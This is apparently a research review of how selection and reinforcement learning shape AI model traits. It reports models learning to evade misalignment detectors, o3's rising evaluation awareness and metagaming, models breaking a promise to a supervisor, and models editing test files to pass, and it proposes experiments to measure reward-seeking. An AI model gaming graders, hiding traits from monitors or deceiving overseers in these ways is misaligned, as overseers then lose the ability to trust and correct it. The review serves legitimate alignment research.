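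Jaderberg and colleagues note that copying also spreads the weights of agents that were merely lucky while exploring. Any other habits of those agents would spread with them. Comparison with separately trained agents shows that the method improves performance, but explaining why a trait spread would require a control in which agents were copied at random.

Models pass on less to their successors through training data. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes one route, in which companies have a model solve problems that a program can check, keep the successful answers, and add them to the next model's training data. Although these answers are selected for success and not for the values they express, Forethought argues that traits can still pass through them, as they did through filtered answers in the experiments of Azarbal, Cloud and their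 colleagues. Forethought expects developers to be able to override specific, easily noticed behaviours, but thinks general attitudes could be harder to change.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, measured how much of a model's ability passes to a new network through text the model wrote. The new network started from random weights and learned to match the predictions of the small model Qwen3-0.6B on Qwen3's own text. After two billion tokens, it beat chance on a set of benchmarks by only about a third as much as Qwen3 did. Most developers would not start from scratch with so little data, so their models could inherit more.

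A training procedure can also be inherited if researchers reuse the procedures behind the models they accepted. This selection can be weak. Suppose half of the 1,000 models came from a procedure that produces bad models 30% of the time, and half from one that does so 10% of the time. The test accepts 72.5% of the first group and 87.5% of the second. If the laboratory next uses each procedure in proportion to its accepted models, the share of bad models falls only from 20% to 19%. Comparing the two failure rates and dropping the worse procedure would cut it to 10%.

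A lineage can also change without anyone choosing among its members. Redwood Research has argued that AI systems are more likely to become misaligned the more times they are modified. A control lineage therefore needs as many rounds of modification as the selected one.

### Correlations among the survivors

Keeping some models and discarding others can create a correlation between unrelated traits. Suppose a laboratory has 400 checkpoints, of which half are good at mathematics and, independently, half are good at writing. The laboratory keeps every checkpoint that is good at either or both.

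| | Good at writing | Bad at writing |
|---|---|---|
| Good at mathematics | 100 kept | 100 kept |
| Bad at mathematics | 100 kept | 100 discarded |

Among the 300 survivors, every checkpoint that is bad at mathematics is good at writing, but only half of those good at mathematics are good at writing too. The correlation between the two traits was zero before selection and −0.5 after. Someone who sees only the survivors might conclude that learning to write well makes a model worse at mathematics. Looking at the discarded checkpoints as well would reveal this selection bias.

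Inheritance makes the bias harder to remove. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static selection, a single filter, from evolutionary selection, in which the survivors reproduce and face selection again. Suppose the choice of training data affects the length of a model's answers, and a laboratory keeps models partly for short answers and partly for politeness. Training data and politeness then become correlated among the models it keeps. Comparing only models with equally long answers removes this correlation.

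The same comparison no longer works in the next generation, because the earlier choice depended on the length of the parents' answers, which an analyst who has only the offspring can't hold fixed. Dai and colleagues prove that evolutionary selection can leave extra dependencies of this kind, and that an analyst using methods designed for a single filter can mistake them for direct causes. Their own method assumes that a separate heritable factor governs each trait, which is doubtful for neural networks, where the same weights contribute to many behaviours.

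Another side effect of choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is that this score tends to overstate the checkpoint's ability, because scores are partly luck. Suppose ten checkpoints would each get 60% of all possible questions right, and each takes its own random test of 200 questions. Luck gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of the ten will score about 65% on average. On a new test it will average 60%, a drop statisticians call regression to the mean. If the checkpoints' true abilities also have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the winner should keep about half of its lead over the average on a second test.

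The same thing happens with traits. If a researcher picks the checkpoint that verifies its work most often, trains it further and finds that it does so less often, the training may not have caused the drop, because the checkpoint's original lead may have been partly luck. Measuring the checkpoint again before the extra training would show how much of the lead was luck. Roe and colleagues took a similar precaution when they repeated the chat runs in which a trait had grown.

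Even a precise score can favour the wrong checkpoint if developers change the model afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studied two common changes: averaging the weights of several checkpoints and combining the outputs of several models. Either change can reverse the ranking of checkpoints, especially when the training data contains many wrong labels. With such data, single models get worse early in training, while averages and combinations work best with models trained for longer.

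### Holding a misalignment test back until training ends

A test can also be part of training, with a penalty for models that fail it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this is much worse than using the test only to accept or reject finished models. The argument starts from three assumptions:

1. Developers have a list of training ideas, and a random idea from the list produces an aligned model 10% of the time.
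2. They have a misalignment detector, a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass.
3. A misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

If training penalises failing the test, MacDermott expects a model that passes to have only about a 10% chance of being aligned, because training would make the small change that lets a misaligned model avoid detection.

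If developers instead train without the test, discard each model that fails and try another idea, the first model to pass is aligned 50% of the time. Out of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass, so developers need five or six runs on average. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a judgement about how gradient training would behave, as MacDermott acknowledges.

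The detector might be worse than this, and aligned models might be rarer. MacDermott accepts that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, an accepted model has a 2% chance of being aligned.

The training ideas might also succeed or fail together, as a commenter on the post pointed out. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who retrain until a model passes will then end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as if they had no test. But a model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% if the first pass comes on the second attempt and about 1% if it comes on the third. So developers who ignore their earlier failures will trust the accepted model too much. Someone replied to the comment, agreeing that the method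 helps only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubting that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy.

Another difficulty is that researchers try variations on whatever scored well rather than picking their next idea at random, so ideas that happen to produce undetected misalignment can be passed on through their choices. MacDermott concedes that this search can overfit to the test, but says experience with validation in machine learning suggests that this is much less of a problem than training on the test.

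A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects the general rule that one should never train on such a test. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate if aligned / pass rate if misaligned) × odds of alignment before the test

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and aligned models pass at 9 times the rate of misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the test can no longer distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. But if that training also raises the share of aligned models to 60%, the developers are still better off than with the 50% they would get by keeping the test out of training.

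The reply suggests that such a rise is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake its answers and its values may still be easy to change. It also disputes how much the third assumption shows, because even if a small change would let a misaligned model pass, whether training makes that change depends on the rest of the loss. Training on a bad test could also make matters worse. If the test rewards a model for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that admits its small flaws might score lower than a misaligned one that never admits any.

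Discarding models until one passes is also unrealistic when each run costs billions of dollars and developers can afford only one or two. According to the reply, a good test is best used on trial runs, to find out which training ideas to abandon.

Both posts reason from assumed numbers. Researchers could measure the difference by planting a hidden trait in many models and training them further. In one arm, they would penalise models during training when a detector found the trait. In the other, they would use the same training without the penalty, then discard the models the detector caught. They would then use a second detector, unused in either arm, to measure how often the trait remained among the models that passed the first. The result might depend on the trait, since some may be much easier to hide than others.

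### Three studies with populations or audiences

Three studies examine what happens when success determines which traits the next model receives. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models, each represented as a list of beliefs. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained real language models to win over audiences. Hintze let tiny language models reproduce, passing on either a piece of text or their weights.

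| Study | What the next model inherits | What sets success | Unselected or randomly selected arm | Replicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eicher | The parent's beliefs, sometimes with random replacements | Score on an alignment test | None described | 50 runs per setting, 53 in the final set |
| El and Zou | The original weights, fine-tuned once on winning messages | Votes of a simulated audience | None described | No repeated training described |
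| Hintze, text | A program that trains the offspring | Working offspring within a computing budget | None described | One population of 100 |
| Hintze, weights | The parent's weights with random changes | Score in a game, or zero if the program fails | None described | 100 populations per mutation rate |

### Beliefs that look better than they are

In Eicher's simulation, each belief has two numbers: its real value to the world, and how good it looks on an alignment test. A deceptive belief looks good but has negative value. Eicher sets the correlation between the two numbers, ρ, and the expected starting share of deceptive beliefs is then

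1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

With no correlation, this gives 25%. After repeated selection on the test score, 34.7% of beliefs were deceptive.

Random selection would have left the average at about 25%, so the rise is evidence of selection even without a control population. But the rise follows almost directly from the rules. Selection favours beliefs that look good, and when ρ is zero, half of those are harmful, so removing every belief that looks bad would bring the deceptive share to 50%.

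Selection increased the share of beliefs that look good, harmful and beneficial alike. This doesn't mean that harmful beliefs became more common. The average real value of the beliefs barely changed, from zero to −0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.120 across runs.

Another part of the simulation draws beliefs from three clusters. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 31.8% of all beliefs ended up deceptive, which Eicher finds troubling. However, the clusters overlap, so the other two can also supply beliefs that look good and do harm. The final figure includes those beliefs but the starting figure doesn't, so the gap between them isn't a measure of selection.

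The simulation is more informative about variation. When children copied their parents exactly, the final share of deceptive beliefs stayed between 19% and 21%, regardless of the strength of selection. Random replacements added variation for selection to act on. In a later set of runs with strong selection, they raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96.

Eicher also tried to reduce deception. Raising the correlation between appearance and value during a run cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Adding mutation and a test that targets common deceptive beliefs brought the reduction to 8.7 points. Some of this reduction followed from the experiment's design, because Eicher improved the evaluator by directly changing the correlation. In the conclusion, Eicher also claims that the combined method significantly improved test scores, but the reported change was −0.006 and not significant.

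### Messages that win an audience

El and Zou had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles. For each item, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people choosing between two versions, and El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version that most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check messages about new items for misleading or harmful content.

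With the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Most other kinds of harmful content also became more common, but disinformation in Llama's posts fell under both methods. Despite the language of market competition, no population of models evolved, because the selection was among answers, as in the judging loop, and stopped after one round.

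No model was trained on randomly chosen messages for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the rise the audience caused. Some changes were also small. When Qwen trained only on winning sales pitches, misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 out of 1,024, which could be chance. Its win rate with customers was only 0.08 points above the 50% expected if training had made no difference. The reported standard deviations come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't show how much the result would vary if El and Zou trained the model again.

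Two of the three headline comparisons in the abstract combine results from different trained models. For instance, the 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama trained on winning messages alone, and that model's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with the audience's comments as well.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic details such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign statements again became more common, by about a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So only some of the original increases appeared with both audiences.

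Although the rules didn't specifically reward false claims, inventing a detail carried little risk because the simulated audience saw only the competing messages, not the product descriptions or news articles they were based on. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrication because they know other things about the world. In a test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This shows the gain in persuasion carried over to people, but not that false claims caused it. A knockout test could check whether they did by removing the false claim from a winning message and having the same audience vote again.

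### Language models that reproduce

In Hintze's first population, each organism was a language model with about 27,000 weights that had learned to write one piece of text. That text was a program that trained a new model to write the same text. Mistakes in the copied text were the mutations. Every organism received the same amount of computation and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. The next generation consisted of 100 offspring drawn at random. An organism could therefore do better by using less computation for training or by making fewer mistakes, since many mistakes stopped the program from working.

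Over 16 generations, the share of offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for this rise. The original organism made 2 exact copies out of 24, one with the first mutation made 12 out of 21, and one with both made 21 out of 25. All 88 working organisms in the last generation descended from carriers of both. These counts are good evidence that the mutations helped their carriers.

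Luck probably played a large part in which mutations spread, because only 7 to 12 organisms worked in each of generations 1 to 3, when the two mutations appeared. One population can't show how often others would improve in the same way. Hintze also made improvement easier by starting with a poor copier and giving it settings that could mutate without breaking the program.

An earlier trial shows how much the outcome depends on the definition of success. Hintze chose parents by how little training they used, without considering whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained supplied 99 of the 100 parents. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

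Hintze then followed single lineages, always continuing from the best offspring. In one, the text included a controller for a game of catching falling blocks, and offspring were selected only on the controller's score. It rose from 47.5% to a perfect score in 107 steps. In another, the text included 100 facts that didn't count towards success. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

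Hintze attributes the changes in unselected text to drift. Drift is less clearly the cause in a third lineage, which carried a short story. Two deletions cut the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Success in that lineage depended partly on using few resources to copy, and a shorter text needs fewer, so selection may have favoured the deletions even though nothing scored the story itself.

In the experiment with weights, each organism wrote a program that copied its own weights with small random changes. The program also contained a controller for the block-catching game. Scores rose from 50% to an average of between 57% and 60%, then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out, but twelve survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly every working organism in those twelve, the same two characters had turned the instruction for changing the weights into a comment, which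 the computer ignores.

Nobody had rewarded exact copying, but it gave an advantage because random changes often broke the program, and an organism that copied itself exactly had no broken offspring. The same change took over in twelve separate populations, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Hintze also tried to remove the advantage by setting the success of exact copies to zero. All 80 populations run under this rule died out, either because harmful mutations accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

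No control can be completely free of selection here, because a broken program can't reproduce, no matter what the experimenter rewards. The closest control would choose parents at random from the working programs. If mutation stopped just as often in that control, selection for game score would not be the cause.

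## Testing the claim that training favours reward-seeking

The claim that training favours reward-seeking worries alignment researchers more than most claims about selection pressure. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn reward by doing the task well, or by working out what the grader will check and supplying that. If the second way earns more reward, training should make reasoning about the grader more common. The finished model might then behave well only where it expects to be graded.

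*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking if its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward hacking is narrower and doesn't require a model to represent a grader, since a model could learn always to skip difficult tests. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. A model can do this and still ignore what the grader rewards.

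In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya wrote that heavy reinforcement learning on capable models "might convergently select for metagaming". Testing this claim requires predicting how fast such reasoning should spread if it earns reward.

### A race between two ways of earning reward

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from 2026, offers a toy model. Sort a model's rollouts on one task into those that contain reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. Let p be the share that contain it, s their average reward, and l the average reward of the others. The post calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill, because habits that work on one task may be useless on another. Then

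expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Since p has to stay between 0 and 1, it is easier to follow its log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. Gradient training changes z in proportion to the slope of expected reward against z. Expected reward rises by s − l per unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) per unit of z, so

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × (s − l)

The gap s − l is the trait's advantage. With a gap of 0.2, the log-odds grow at a rate of 0.002 when 1% of rollouts are reward-seeking and 0.05 when half are, which is 25 times as fast. Barzdukas and colleagues' equations for mixtures of planted policies give the same rule for two policies, except for a factor of two that comes from giving each policy its own score.

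Both skills also improve with practice, and faster when more rollouts use them. The post calls a skill's underlying speed of improvement its learnability. While reward-seeking is rare, nearly all rollouts use the local skill, so the gap may close before reward-seeking has spread.

For example, suppose reward-seeking rollouts start at 1% and earn 0.6, while the others earn 0.4, and gradient training changes the habit's frequency and both skills at the same basic speed. If the reward gap stayed at 0.2, reward-seeking would take about 540 units of time to reach half of all rollouts, but the local skill takes only about 3.3 units to climb from 0.4 to 0.6. After that, reward-seeking is at a disadvantage and declines. On a single task, it can win if the local skill improves slowly enough, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake it.

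Training on several tasks can change how fast reward-seeking grows relative to local skills, because what a model learns on one task can transfer to others. Suppose that each push towards reward-seeking on one task also gives half as large a push on every other task, and that local skills don't transfer at all. With N tasks, the log-odds of reward-seeking then grow 1 + (N − 1)/2 times as fast, while local skills improve no faster than before. In the example, reward-seeking rises from 1% to only about 1.2% before local skills catch up if there are 100 tasks, but it passes 50% if there are 1,000. If it started out ten times rarer, it would need roughly ten times as many tasks.

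This leads to the post's main prediction, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the number of tasks needed falls along a nearly straight line as the starting frequency rises. Simulations with up to 10,000 different tasks, and more transfer between similar ones, showed the same pattern. The actual numbers of tasks in those simulations mean little, because the scale was adjusted to make different arrangements of tasks match at one point.

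### What the toy model assumes

The prediction rests on these assumptions:

1. Every rollout either contains reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't.
2. Reward-seeking earns more at the start, at least on average across tasks.
3. Both ways of working can eventually earn full reward.
4. Practising one way doesn't improve the other.
5. Reward-seeking transfers between tasks at least as well as local skills do.
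6. Transfer from different tasks simply adds up.
7. Training covers all the tasks at once.

The author thinks it is unrealistic to assume that practising one way never helps the other. If local skills also helped reward-seeking rollouts, reward-seeking would spread more easily. Training on progressively harder tasks, instead of on all the tasks at once, seemed to make little difference when the author tried it.

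The selection-pressure claim depends most on the assumption that reward-seeking earns more reward at the start. The toy model calculates the effect of such an advantage but can't show that there is one. The argument for expecting one is that a capable model that can infer what gets rewarded should do well by aiming at it, unless training penalises long reasoning.

Some readers thought the toy model overstated the advantage of reward-seeking. One wanted it to account for the effort of reasoning about what the tests check. This reader argued that knowing what they check is of little use to a model that can't write the program, and that a model that can write it may not gain enough from the extra reasoning to justify the effort. Another reader suggested that drives specific to one context might make the best strategies easier to find, in which case local skills would improve faster than reward-seeking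 ones.

Another objection is that reward-seeking isn't the only trait that transfers well. Arithmetic also helps on many tasks. If varied training favours whatever transfers, it should favour arithmetic and checking answers as well as reasoning about graders, and much of what it favours may be harmless.

In the discussion, the author said the intended contrast was between taking actions that lead to high reward and thinking about the grading process in order to optimise for it. A commenter objected that this confuses whether a model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as part of a world it could alter. For example, a model rewarded for its user's exercise could scheme to force the user onto a treadmill without considering changing the reward signal. Anyone counting reward-seeking rollouts has to choose between these distinctions first, since they would give different counts.

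### Spreading without beating the best alternative

Reward-seeking could also displace honest reasoning that earns just as much reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a model with three ways of thinking. One is aligned, one is misaligned but gives the same answers as the first during training, and one usually fails. The reward depends only on the answers, so it favours neither of the successful ways.

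Suppose the misaligned way starts at 20% of rollouts, the aligned way at 10% and the failing way at 70%, and that the first two always get a reward of 1 and the last gets 0. The average reward is 0.3, so both successful ways are 0.7 above average. Under gradient training, each one's score grows in proportion to its share times this advantage, which is 0.14 for the misaligned way and 0.07 for the aligned way. Both gain at the expense of the failing way, but the misaligned way gains more because it started with a larger share, and the ratio of misaligned to aligned rollouts keeps growing. Barzdukas and colleagues had proved this for any set of equally good policies, as long as there is a worse one to displace.

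If the two successful ways start equally common, luck in the first samples can decide which one dominates. The reward curve looks the same whichever wins. Geodesic warns that toy models don't prove language models behave this way, and that the exact dynamics depend on the formula that turns scores into probabilities.

This complicates the claim that reward-seeking spreads because it earns reward. In Geodesic's example, misaligned reasoning spreads because it earns more reward than failing does, but it prevails over aligned reasoning because it was more common at the start. A test of the claim therefore has to compare reward-seeking with the best alternative as well as with the average.

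A behaviour that starts out more common may lose its lead if another earns more reward, as in Chen, Li and Zou's example of a rare but better reasoning pattern. In Geodesic's version, solving tasks honestly earns 0.8 and starts out much more common than a hack that earns 1, but the hack eventually takes over.

### Reasoning about evaluation during o3's training

The best-documented real case is a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Schoen and other researchers reported in September 2025 how its reasoning changed during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run had not trained it on tasks of that kind. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. The broader habit of metagaming rose on both kinds of test, as judged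 by a program that reads the model's reasoning.

In a test where the model can falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

In another test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. There was no such increase when they told it that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. So the increase depends on the incentive given in the prompt, and the model wasn't just learning to repeat a phrase everywhere.

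These measurements come from a single run, with no comparison run in which reasoning about the grader brought no reward. The rise could therefore reflect an advantage, a head start, hitchhiking on more thorough reasoning, or a bias in the algorithm. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over this period, so if metagaming did increase reward, it probably did so in some other way, such as by helping the model anticipate legitimate tests.

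Counting metagaming in written reasoning also has problems. The judging program may misidentify it, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical forum post, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming. A model may also stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them. In the test with safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers at the end of this run to 2.7% in the released o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest for better reasons or had only stopped mentioning oversight.

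### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

Researchers can change what a model believes about its grader and see whether it acts differently, which avoids relying on what the model writes. A team from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise it as a test.

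Their method has four steps:

1. Choose two incompatible ways of writing code, such as list comprehensions and for-loops, which are two ways to build a list in the programming language Python.
2. Generate thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages. In one set, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
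4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The documents describe what each party prefers but never show a model acting on those preferences, since the copies might otherwise imitate what they read. Each set has to cover both the grader's and the users' preferences because of a problem in early trials. A model that had read only about the grader's preference could infer that users shared it and follow it to please them. When the two disagree, following the grader means going against the users.

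Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that copy and to the original model's existing tendency to favour the grader.

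They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the o3 run. Successive checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less across checkpoints. Later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have made them respond more strongly to every party.

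The same method works for honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
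| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the planted beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the documents that said the grader rewards finishing changed its behaviour little. Most of the change came from the documents that said the grader rewards honesty. The difference between checkpoints also appeared in the test with safety logs.

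The comparison has some weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy for each combination of checkpoint, pair of parties, coding feature and direction. Their error ranges reflect the number of answers they sampled from each copy, not how much the results would vary if they fine-tuned the copies again. Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, and all the checkpoints come from one run of one model family.

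The method might stop working on later models. A reader of the researchers' forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust such documents. Højmark and colleagues also worry that a model aware of the belief change might hide its preferences.

### Models that learned to exploit tests

Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues planted opposite beliefs in these models and in the versions from before this training, and measured how much more often each used comprehensions when it believed the grader preferred them. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the difference rose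 with training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The documents never mentioned editing test files, so both models had apparently learned something at least somewhat broader than that one trick. But the untrained originals are not a full control, because ordinary reinforcement learning on programming might also make a model more sensitive to its grader. Training a third copy on the same problems, with test files it can't edit, would show how much of the rise came from exploiting the tests.

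### Which half of the claim these experiments address

Planting opposite beliefs is an intervention, and it shows that beliefs about the grader influence what these models do. But the researchers changed the finished checkpoint, not how much the o3 run had rewarded reward-seeking. The growth between checkpoints is therefore still an observation, even though each point came from a careful experiment.

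A result from Anthropic comes closer to testing whether reward-seeking raises reward. Højmark and colleagues report that, according to the system card for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic's published account of the model's tests), weakening the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is a knockout test on something close to the trait. But weakening any strong internal signal might disrupt a model, so a useful control would weaken an unrelated signal by the same amount. Even a clean result would show only that thinking about the grader raised reward at that point, not that it had spread for that reason.

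### An experiment that sets the advantage

*Physics of RL* argues that testing the toy model on existing training runs would be hopeless, because nobody could examine each assumption separately. It instead proposes experiments on small models, in four stages. Researchers would first create tasks on which reward-seeking reasoning earns more reward, then fine-tune a model to use such reasoning often enough for it to appear in a short training run. Next, they would train on each task alone to see whether the reasoning spreads faster when its reward advantage is larger, and measure how far it transfers to the other tasks. Finally, they would train on sets of tasks to see whether reasoning that starts out rarer can still become dominant when the set is more varied.

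To test whether a habit spreads because it earns more reward or for some other reason, researchers should be able to make the reward gap between two habits positive, zero or negative without changing anything else. Suppose every problem allows two output formats, one recommended in a note about the grader and the other shown in an example from the user. The researchers give the model two habits of about equal length, reasoning from the grader's note and reasoning from the user's example. For each problem, they choose at random which format earns the reward.

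If the grader's format wins 80% of the time, reasoning from the note earns an average reward of 0.8 and reasoning from the example earns 0.2, a gap of 0.6. The gap is zero at 50% and −0.6 at 20%. When 10% of rollouts start with grader reasoning, the growth equation predicts that the log-odds of grader reasoning will at first rise at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.054 in the 80% arm, stay level on average in the 50% arm and fall at a rate of 0.054 in the 20% arm. At a starting frequency of 50%, the predicted rates are 0.15 in the 80% arm and −0.15 in the 20% arm.

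| What the researchers vary | Result if advantage drives the spread | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| How often the grader's format wins: 80%, 50% or 20% | Grader reasoning rises, stays level on average or falls | An algorithm that favours this kind of text whatever it earns |
| Which habit starts out more common, with a gap of zero and some rollouts that fail | The ratio between the two habits stays the same on average | A head start |
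| Whether both habits also include an irrelevant remark | The remark doesn't consistently spread | A bias towards longer answers, or hitchhiking |
| The random seed, with many runs per arm | Arms differ by more than runs within an arm | Drift |
| The number of kinds of task, with gaps of 0.6 and zero | More kinds of task help grader reasoning only when it pays | Variety that changes reasoning by some other route |

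The head-start arms need some failing rollouts, because a habit can increase its lead over an equally rewarded one only if there is worse behaviour to displace. Geodesic has called for a similar experiment, in which researchers plant a trait that doesn't affect reward, vary how common it is at the start, and measure how common it ends up.

Another useful arm would fine-tune the model on successful answers, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did when they studied new reasoning strategies. If grader reasoning spread in that arm too, clipping and other features specific to reinforcement learning algorithms couldn't be the whole cause.

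Researchers would also have to check that the reward gap stays the size they set, because a model might learn to write about the user and then choose the grader's format anyway. At several checkpoints, they could begin the model's answers with each kind of reasoning, let it finish, and compare the rewards. In the arms with many kinds of task, they should train until reward stops rising. The toy model's prediction concerns the end of training, and a fixed budget gives each task less practice as the number of tasks grows.

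Barzdukas and colleagues' July 2026 experiments meet some of these requirements. They used several seeds and reversed which of two policies was rewarded, but the planted traits were names and languages, not reasoning about a grader. In another experiment, they planted twenty policies, one for each possible set of three labels out of six. Each policy answered questions with its three labels and refused the rest. They then trained the model on questions with the labels A, D and F. The only policy that answered all three almost completely replaced the others, and accuracy on questions with the other three labels fell to zero. This supports one part of the toy model, that a policy which works on every training task can displace policies that work on only some. But they didn't vary the number of labels used in training, so the experiment doesn't test whether more varied training increases the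 effect.

Even if grader reasoning followed the growth equation in a small model, it might have spread in o3 for other reasons. To find out, a laboratory could start two training runs from the same early checkpoint of a large model. One would continue the original training. The other would use the same problems but change the grading so that guessing what the tests check earns no extra reward, for instance by replacing tests that have predictable gaps with more thorough ones. The laboratory could then plant opposite beliefs in each final model to see whether the second was less sensitive to the grader than the first.
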